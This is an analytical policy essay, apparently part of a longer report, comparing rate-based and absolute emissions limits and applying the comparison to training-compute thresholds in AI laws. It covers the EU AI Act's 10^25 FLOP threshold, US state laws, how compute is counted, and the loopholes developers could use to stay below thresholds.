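Holland and colleagues found that a fixed past baseline, like the one suggested above for car makers, would remove the subsidy, because dividing this year's emissions by output in some past year turns the rate standard into a limit on total emissions. Updating the baseline brings most of the subsidy back. If the denominator is average output over the previous five years, a company that discounts future money at 5 per cent a year still gets about 87 per cent of the original subsidy, because each unit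 it makes today loosens its limit for the next five years.

The same reasoning applies to any policy that limits a rate when its real target is a total. Holland and colleagues cite research on South African schools, which came under political pressure to raise their pass rates in the school-leaving exam. The pass rate increased after 1997, but the number of pupils who passed fell slightly.

### Rate or tonnage under the Clean Power Plan

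In August 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule for carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The EPA expected the power sector's emissions in 2030 to be 32 per cent below their 2005 level (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The plan set rates of 1,305 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) for steam plants, which mostly burn coal, and 771 for efficient gas plants, according to EPA guidance to the states. Each state could choose a "rate-based" goal in pounds per MWh or a "mass-based" goal in total tons.

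The EPA derived the tonnages from the rates. *Strategic Policy Choice in State-Level Regulation* (Bushnell, Holland and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic method as multiplying a state's target rate by the sum of its 2012 generation and twice the growth the EPA projected in renewable power. The two goals were therefore equivalent only if the state's output matched the number the EPA had used. A state's tonnage goal did not rise if its plants generated more.

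The goals also differed in what a state had to measure. With a tonnage goal, a wind farm or a home-insulation programme helped by reducing emissions from the chimneys, where regulators could measure them. With a rate goal, the state had to verify the megawatt-hours the wind farm generated and the insulation saved, then credit them in calculating its rate, according to the EPA (2015). Savings are much harder to check than chimney emissions because the state has to estimate how much electricity people would otherwise have used.

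Bushnell and colleagues asked which goal a state would choose. At a given carbon price, a rate standard lowers electricity prices for consumers and raises profits for the plants it covers, because part of every plant's emissions is free. Both groups therefore prefer it whatever other states do. The state treasury loses the revenue it could have raised by selling permits, and plants outside the rule, such as existing nuclear and hydroelectric stations, lose because their electricity sells for less. The added emissions also harm everyone.

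When some states on a shared grid limit emission rates and others limit total emissions, the grid can use the wrong plants. Suppose the coal plant in the earlier example generates power for $20 per MWh and the gas plant for $30. Carbon damage of $20 a tonne brings the full cost to society to $40 for coal and $38 for gas, so the gas plant should run first. But if the coal plant is in a state with a rate standard of 0.7 tonnes per MWh, its owner faces a cost of only $26. The gas plant, in a state with an absolute limit, faces its full $38, so the grid operator takes the coal power first.

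In a simulation of the western US grid, a single absolute limit across all the states reduced emissions by 71 million tonnes, or about 21 per cent, and left society about $2 billion better off. Separate limits in each state reduced that gain by about $200 million, and separate rate standards reduced it by more. The simulation assumes that a 10 per cent rise in the price of electricity reduces demand by only about half a per cent, which limits the damage from an output subsidy. Bushnell and colleagues prove that if demand didn't respond to price at all, a well-coordinated rate standard would be as efficient as an absolute limit. The subsidy does more harm where lower prices lead buyers to use much more.

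Nobody could test these predictions against the states' behaviour, because the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before any state had to comply, and the EPA repealed it in 2019.

### China's move towards absolute caps

China has run a rate-based system on a far larger scale. Its national carbon market opened in 2021, covering power plants. A company receives free allowances for each unit it produces, such as a megawatt-hour of coal power, up to a benchmark. A company that emits more than its allowances must buy the difference, and one that emits less can sell its surplus. The Asia Society's *The Transition From an Intensity to an Absolute Emissions Cap* calls this a "bottom-up" cap because the national total is the sum of the companies' individual allowances. It attributes the choice to the character of China's economic development and its partly reformed electricity market.

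Emissions covered by the market rose about 16 per cent, from 4.5 billion tonnes in 2021 to 5.2 billion in 2024, according to S&P Global. The allowances may not have caused the rise, since a growing economy would have used more electricity anyway, but the system had no limit on total emissions that could have stopped it.

In March 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium smelting to China's carbon market. That August, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that industries with fairly stable emissions will have absolute caps from 2027. By 2030 China intends to have a full cap-and-trade system, in which the government fixes the total number of allowances and companies trade them. Higher production will then no longer automatically bring a company more allowances, according to *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap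 and expand scope*, from ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets. A senior official at the environment ministry told People's Daily, in *中国カーボン市場で初めての国務院文書*, that the ministry would set the total in advance and divide it among companies from the top down.

In late 2026 China's carbon market still limits emission rates. The ministry's September allocation plan gives all four industries free allowances for 2026 based on emissions intensity and keeps the 2025 method for steel, cement and aluminium, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (高, 2026). On 21 October a deputy environment minister, Li Gao, said that the market covered about 8.3 billion tonnes, more than 65 per cent of China's carbon dioxide emissions, and would add petrochemicals and chemicals by 2027. The ministry still plans to cap total emissions in the stable industries first, according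 to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *全国碳排放交易量累计突破十亿吨大关*.

Starting with stable industries makes it easier to choose a sensible cap, but the cap will limit emissions least where they are growing fastest. Li also restated a target of cutting emissions per unit of product by about 3 per cent across the market. This target is also a rate, so output growth of just over 3 per cent would cancel its effect on total emissions.

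### When a rate standard is the better rule

There is a good case for rate standards when a regulator can't predict demand for a product, because a fixed limit can become very expensive if demand turns out to be high. Holland and colleagues give the example of RECLAIM, a California market in air-pollution permits that nearly collapsed during the state's electricity crisis, when critics argued that its rigid limits were pushing up power prices. A rate standard would have let emissions rise along with generation. This argument is strongest where a temporary rise in emissions does little lasting harm.

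The argument for rate limits is weaker as a general case for encouraging growth. Companies already earn money from products that people value, and a growing company under a tradable limit can buy permits from others. An extra subsidy makes sense if the product benefits people who don't pay for it, or if a company with little competition is keeping output low to raise its price. If the only worry is unexpected demand, Holland and colleagues suggest giving each company an allowance based on a fixed share of what its competitors produce. The allowance grows with the market, but a company can't enlarge it by raising its own output.

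Rate standards also help keep production from moving to places without a rule. If a steelmaker has to pay for every tonne it emits, a foreign competitor that pays nothing may take its customers and emit just as much. The output subsidy offsets part of that disadvantage, which Bushnell and colleagues accept as a legitimate use for it. The European Union gives its manufacturers free allowances for the same reason, using benchmarks based on the cleanest 10 per cent of plants making each product, but within an absolute limit on the whole market's emissions. Since 2026 it has been gradually replacing free allowances for goods such as steel with a carbon charge on imports, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*. A regulator has much less need for the subsidy if it can charge imports this way, and no need for it if outsiders can't serve the same customers.

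The remaining defence is that cleaner output may replace something worse. China's environment ministry presents this as a merit of its market, which encourages companies with advanced low-carbon technology to produce more. Power companies closed about 200 small, outdated generating units in three years, according to SMM's *Ministry of Ecology and Environment Releases National Carbon Market Development Report*. Whether this reduces emissions depends on how much of the new output is a replacement. If a fraction d of it replaces the dirtier product, total emissions fall only when

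d > β_L / β_H

Gas emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh and coal emits 1, so at least 40 per cent of the new gas power has to replace coal to keep emissions from rising. In the last row of the electricity company's table, gas rose by 15 million MWh and coal fell by 5 million, so only a third of the new gas power replaced coal and emissions went up. The same test applies to the two AI developers in the earlier example. Birch caused a tenth as many incidents per query as Alder, so Birch's growth would reduce harm if more than a tenth of its new queries would otherwise have gone to Alder.

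A rate standard affects only the care a company takes with each unit of output, so a regulator that also needs to control total harm has to set both a rate limit, E ≤ rQ, and a total limit, E ≤ L, where E is emissions, Q is output, r is the permitted rate and L is the permitted total. If the rate is 0.7 tonnes per MWh and the total is 70 million tonnes, an electricity company may emit more as it generates more power, but only until it reaches 100 million MWh. Beyond that point the total is the tighter limit, and generating more power does not allow the company to emit more.

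## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The main AI laws use size, usually measured by training compute, to decide which developers must test and report, whereas emissions laws limit pollution itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives practical reasons for using compute. Developers can estimate it before training a model, outsiders can check the figure afterwards, and the largest training runs cost too much for small companies and universities. The article recommends compute only as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny and that regulators can update.

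### The laws and their thresholds

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter tier | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP (indication) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Published July 2025, not binding |
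| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with stricter rules above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | Above 10^26 and over $100 million in computing costs, plus distilled models | Safety plans and incident reports | Replaced by the March 2026 amendments |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Above 10^26 | Duties modelled on California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
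| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Transparency and safety duties, heaviest above $500 million in revenue | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Above 10^26 | A federal definition of frontier models | Draft in the House of Representatives |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
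| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | Risk assessment and mitigation, monitoring of safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |

The EU figure creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the stricter tier, using other criteria such as its number of users.

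The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) judge that a developer usually knows before the main training run begins, because it has to commit the chips to it.

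Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). An amending law that took effect in July postponed many other parts of the Act but left the rules for these models on schedule (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

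The Commission has not changed the 10^25 threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April it still had not committed to a change. The official text of 27 July 2026 gives 10^25, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments to late November, mentions no amendment. Parliament and the member states have at least three months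 to object to a delegated act, so a new figure is very unlikely to apply before 2027.

The lower EU figure helps developers work out whether a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model below it may be. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10^23 FLOP were unrepresentative, because academic and non-profit groups had trained them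 purely for research. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

In the United States, the three states have adopted the figure from the revoked executive order, although New York at first added other conditions. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that New York's March 2026 amendments removed the $100 million cost test and the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. Removing the cost test strengthened the law, because falling computing prices would eventually have exempted models well above 10^26 FLOP. But the law is weaker without coverage of distilled models. A developer can use a very large model to produce a smaller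 one with much of the same ability, and the smaller one may escape the law if the compute spent on the larger one does not count towards it. This is harder for developers without a large model of their own, so the gap gives some advantage to those that have one.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Neither figure marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose 10^25 to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Epoch AI's data fit this explanation, with no model above 10^25 FLOP before 2023 and four in 2023, the year EU negotiators agreed on the Act. The largest of the four, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in training.

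President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to cross it in February 2025. Maldonado also argues that none of these definitions has a strong technical basis. This criticism is fair for the exact numbers, which are round powers of ten, but each threshold had a recognizable purpose in 2023. The EU's covered the leading models of the day, and the American one was set for the next generation.

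The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to five-fold a year, so the tenfold difference between the two thresholds amounts to only about a year and a half of growth.

### Counts and forecasts

In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the following totals, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

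| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate combines past growth in training compute (6.3-fold) with a forecast based on chip supply and use (3.4-fold), giving the forecast three times as much weight. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models, and for later years 30 per cent. They assumed that the largest model each year would take between 5 and 50 per cent of this training compute.

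Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest had used about 90 per cent of the compute, models in the next band down about 9 per cent, and so on. They assumed this pattern would continue. They drew models at random from each band until the band's compute ran out, and ran the whole simulation 1,000 times to get the ranges.

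The method's ranges include the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is an easy test because the data used to build it cover the same years. The forecasts probably undercount models overall, since Epoch AI's database includes only notable ones. They could still overcount models under EU law, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe.

Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would be above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for an agency to plan its staffing around.

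In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models above 10^26 lags the number above 10^25 by two years. They estimate 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026. Raising the EU threshold tenfold would therefore return the number of covered models to its level of two years ago, and within another two years it would be back to its current level.

### The incentive to stay below a fixed threshold

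A fixed threshold only adds duties as a model grows, so developers have an incentive to stay below it. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to 0.99 × 10^25, lose little performance and avoid the presumption. If many did this, models would bunch just under the threshold, whereas Japan's cars clustered on the heavier side of each weight step. Outsiders would find this bunching hard to detect because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

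Companies competing to build the best model have little incentive to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, since their training runs are far above it and stopping there would leave them years behind. A mid-sized developer near the threshold has a stronger incentive. The EU reduces the benefit of stopping just short by allowing the Commission to designate models below the threshold. California's definition relies on compute alone, so a model trained with just under 10^26 operations is outside the law, however capable it is.

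A developer near a fixed threshold can also stay below it by reporting too little compute. If the threshold instead depends on the largest model, that model's developer can benefit from reporting too much. The duties depend on what developers declare, and in November 2026 a group of organizations including The Future Society urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those declarations, as Uuk reported.

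### When the threshold follows the largest model

Suppose a developer called Cedar sells three models, trained with 10^26, 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rival called Dogwood sells one trained with 4 × 10^25. A rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers all four models. Cedar then trains a new model with 10^27 FLOP, which raises the threshold to 10^26.

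| Rule | Cedar's covered models, before and after | Dogwood's covered models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 3, then 4 | 1, then 1 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 3, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| Raised to 10^26 at the next review | 3, then 4 until the review and 2 after it | 1, then 1 until the review and 0 after it |

If the duties were the EU's, the relative rule would free Cedar from reporting serious incidents involving its two smaller models and from protecting those models against theft. Dogwood would get the same relief even though it had done nothing.

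Cedar would not train a model with 10^27 FLOP just to save on compliance, because the run would take a single A100 chip about 5 million weeks at its rated speed. The reward matters more for cheaper decisions, such as when to announce a run and how to count its compute. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold tied to the frontier could lead the top laboratories to disclose information strategically to influence it. Cedar would publicize the largest figure it could defend if it wanted relief for its older models, but it might keep its largest run quiet if it wanted its smaller rivals to stay regulated.

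Several changes would weaken the reward. The law could keep a model's obligations in place after release even if the threshold rises, so that a new flagship would not exempt models already on the market. The regulator could also calculate each developer's threshold from its competitors' models only, much as Holland and colleagues proposed for emissions allowances. Cedar's growth would then raise Dogwood's threshold but not its own. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in leading models' training compute, which would make it less sensitive to a single training run.

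### Arguing that a model is behind the frontier

The EU's rebuttal procedure can reward growth in a similar way. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so an obvious argument is that the developer's model is weaker than they are. Maldonado describes the rebuttal in these terms.

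Such an argument gets easier each time someone releases a stronger model. Suppose Cedar plans to release both its 10^27 FLOP model and a new one of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it releases the smaller model first, that model may be among the best available, and Cedar has little to argue. If it releases the larger model first, Cedar can point out that the smaller one is well behind, even though the smaller model's capabilities are the same in either case.

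The procedure limits how often this can work. The developer has to submit its arguments when it notifies the Commission, and it has to prove them. Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission itself has designated. Their developers have to wait at least six months and give reasons that have arisen since the designation. Progress at the frontier might count as such a reason.

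The Commission could remove the reward by judging models on what they can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack, regardless of how they rank. The Act makes this harder because, according to the guidelines, it treats systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. The provider of a model that has fallen behind therefore has a legal argument for removing it from the tier, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

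### Fixed, revised and relative thresholds

How a threshold should be updated depends on its purpose, which Erben and colleagues say the EU needs to clarify. If a regulator wants an early look at the newest models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. If it wants to cover every model above a certain level of capability, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months.

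At these rates, the two purposes lead to very different thresholds. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Had 10^25 been the right figure then, the right figure 27 months later would have been:

| Purpose | Threshold after 27 months |
|---|---|
| Cover the same level of capability | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Keep pace with the largest training runs | 2.3 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

The second figure is roughly 200 to 300 times the first. Both rates come from data up to 2024 and may have changed since, but the gap between the figures will keep widening as long as the largest runs keep growing and algorithms keep improving. Article 51 does not specify which figure to follow. Under it, the Commission must consider algorithmic improvements, which favour a lower threshold, and hardware efficiency, which makes large runs cheaper and so brings more models over any fixed threshold.

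Erben and colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances, so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could examine properly. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would bring in many older models and overwhelm the regulator. They also argue that a capability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since defenders can use newer models to find and repair weaknesses. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as useful to that person after better models appear.

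A relative threshold keeps the workload steady. Kumar and Manning expect that in each year from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models will be within a factor of ten of the largest, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35 across those years. Their totals for fixed thresholds are cumulative, but subtracting the median total for 2027 from the one for 2028 implies about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, around three times as many as the relative threshold would cover.

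If a rule covers the 15 top-ranked models, a developer that releases five versions of its flagship can take five of the places and push other developers' models off the list. Counting each model family once would prevent this.

Periodic revision falls between a fixed and a relative threshold. If regulators raise the threshold whenever too many models have crossed it, older and smaller models still drop below it as the industry grows, just later than under a relative rule. Each developer has less influence over the result, as with Europe's car rules, where the reference mass followed the average of all makers. Erben and colleagues note that developers could still time their projects and disclosures around predictable reviews. With reviews every six months, the regulator also has to set the threshold high enough to allow for the largest training runs to double in size before the next review.

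The JRC study is not entirely consistent about who should update the thresholds. Its summary proposes reviews twice a year, while its chapter on thresholds leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. A permanent body could react faster to a breakthrough, but developers would find it harder to plan, since the threshold could change during a training run that takes two to six months. To partly address this, the study suggests publishing the range in which future thresholds are likely to fall.

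A binding schedule would go further. If the law set the threshold now at 10^26 for 2027 and 4 × 10^26 for 2028, no developer could raise it by training or reporting a larger model, so there would be no size incentive. But the schedule wouldn't adjust to unexpected developments. It would also continue to release models of a given capability from regulation each year, whether or not anyone had shown them to be safe.

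### Whether to raise, keep or replace the EU's line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this would reduce the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. At the growth rates the JRC study uses, the largest training runs would use about five or six times as much compute fourteen months after the reform, so the regulator would soon have to raise the threshold again to keep the number of models above it at 10 or 20.

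Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany have also pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

The case for a higher threshold rests largely on the regulator's limited capacity. The Commission's AI Office had 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team in July 2026, according to Soares. But the office can set priorities without a change in the law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Under the present threshold, developers of the remaining models would still have to report serious incidents and protect their systems.

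Keeping the threshold low also partly offsets the effect of better algorithms, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. But it burdens developers whose models pose little danger. Maldonado calls this burden a compliance tax and adds that a category with hundreds of members is no longer reserved for exceptional risks. Any developer above 10^25 FLOP has spent millions of dollars on computing, so it can probably afford an evaluation and a security plan, but that becomes less certain as computing gets cheaper.

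Some objections to compute thresholds apply wherever the threshold is set. Erben and colleagues describe a future in which developers keep reusing the same base model and improve it with methods that need little additional compute. Capabilities would then rise while the official compute figure barely changed, and a threshold would no longer identify the most advanced models. They found no sign of this in their chapter on thresholds, but they acknowledge in their summary that the link between capability and compute in the main training run has already weakened, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning when people use them.

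Maldonado would replace the fixed figure with a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write the definition and update it regularly. Maldonado wants it to be "dynamic", so that it continues to cover a small number of models at the frontier. Covering dangerous capabilities can conflict with covering only the frontier. If the definition covers any model that can give substantial help with a biological weapon, a model stays covered even after its developer or a rival builds a larger one. If it covers only models close to the best available, each new flagship will remove some older models from coverage, as happens with a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run.

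## Parameter count and training compute as measures

Training compute depends on how many parameters a model has and how much data its developer trains it on. For most language models, a simple approximation relates the three:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Erben and colleagues explain that the six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

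A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token and reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters reaches it after about 8.3 trillion. With that much training, both models reach the compute threshold, but a threshold of 150 billion parameters would apply only to the second.

The approximation leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, but this rarely matters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a more detailed calculation.

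### Why parameter count is easier to alter

The European Commission's guidelines include two small language models as examples. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The other has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission prefers compute partly because it combines parameters and data in one number, so the law doesn't need a separate threshold for each.

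For many recent models, the parameter count itself is ambiguous. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, known as experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters are the ones that process a given token. Only active parameters add to the arithmetic, so Erben and colleagues use them for N. Suppose a developer trains one model of each kind on 15 trillion tokens:

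| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Mixture of experts | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The mixture-of-experts model has ten times as many total parameters as the dense one, but half as many active parameters. A law that limited total parameters would push developers towards dense models, and one that limited active parameters would push them towards using more experts, but neither change would make a model safer.

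Developers can also shrink a model without losing much ability, by training a smaller model for longer or by removing parameters after training. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the language model developer Cohere, cites research in which engineers removed a large share of a network's weights without affecting its performance.

Enlarging a model is easier still. A developer can copy every neuron in a layer and halve the weights that lead out of each original and each copy. The layer then has twice as many neurons, and the model gives the same answers as before. This takes almost no computing, so a rule that allowed more harm for each billion parameters would be very easy to exploit. Padding training compute costs roughly $7 million for each 10^25 FLOP, according to a figure that Erben and colleagues cite, though a developer could avoid that cost by misreporting the compute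 it used. Compute is therefore the safer measure for any rule that is more lenient when the number is larger, although such a rule would still give developers a reason to waste compute.

### Counting from chips or from the model

Instead of using the model's structure, a developer can estimate compute from its hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve, typically 20 to 60 per cent when training language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilization, they would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a plausible length for a large training run, so the two methods are consistent.

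Counting operations from hardware works for any training method, and companies are less secretive about their chips than about the design of their models. But the total can't be broken down by technique, and it omits work on computers that the developer doesn't control. Counting operations from the model's structure can separate the stages of training, but the regulator then has to know the design and the amount of data.

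In Epoch AI's data on 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both and that the regulator average them. They recommend a geometric mean in the main text but a harmonic mean in the annex. If one method gave 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean just below it.

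The European Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. A developer near the threshold gains by choosing the method that gives the lower figure.

Outsiders can do little to check the compute figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to verify those figures.

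### Which operations count

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, but developing a model involves many kinds of computation. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

The second condition can matter a great deal. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10^11. A regulator that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Language-model developers increasingly use a related method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

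The European Commission starts from a broader principle, that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then lists exclusions. The two approaches agree on much but not all:

| Item | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) | Exclude if other developers could reuse it | Count if private, including rejected samples; exclude if public |
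| Distillation | Exclude the larger model's own training; count outputs it produces specifically for the smaller model | Exclude the larger model's own training; count the generation of private data |
| Reinforcement learning | Count the model's attempts | Count the attempts under the general principle; exclude the training of separate models that score them |
| Discarded experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
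| Merged models | Count a shared base once and add each model's separate training | Count the training of all the weights that went into the merger |
| Number precision | Count every operation equally, with an exception for one-bit models | Count every operation equally |

Erben and colleagues acknowledge a conflict with the AI Act over synthetic data, because the Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities that count toward training compute. The Commission follows the preamble but exempts publicly available synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This exemption seems to let a developer lower its compute count by publishing its synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer posts the data online, the total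 drops to 8 × 10^24, although the model is the same.

Combining models creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer assembles ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's wording implies a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component here, which is 10^25 FLOP, because combining models this way may add little new ability. They admit that a developer could use this counting rule to hide compute.

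Precision is the number of digits a chip keeps in each calculation. Halving it typically doubles a chip's speed but doesn't change the number of operations. The JRC study makes an exception for experimental models that store each parameter in about one bit. For these it suggests replacing the 6 in the formula with 0.16, which would reduce a count of 10^25 FLOP to about 2.7 × 10^23. The study derives 0.16 from the operations' energy use, which is a mistake if the aim is to count operations, because using less energy per operation doesn't reduce their number.

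However training compute is counted, it cannot reflect the effect of techniques that use very little of it. The Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model on which answers people prefer. This was roughly one part in 80,000 of the model's total compute, but it helped raise the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

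### Ways to land below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get more ability from less training compute. It supports thresholds and aims to find their weak points so that lawmakers can fix them.

| Technique | Their estimate | Treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and other reuse of models | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Excludes the larger model's training |
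| Heavy fine-tuning | 14.4 per cent more compute cuts prediction error by 2 per cent | Counts if the original developer does it |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 per cent less training compute | Counts both stages |
| More inference | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference per request | Does not count inference by users |

Distillation is the most worrying case, and it leaves the same gap in the EU's rules as in New York's amended law. Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter model using 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. The model generates a trillion tokens of training data, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The developer then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated trillion, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total is 7.1 × 10^24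 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

EU law might still cover the large model. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service. It is unclear from the Commission's guidelines whether making training data for another model counts as such a process.

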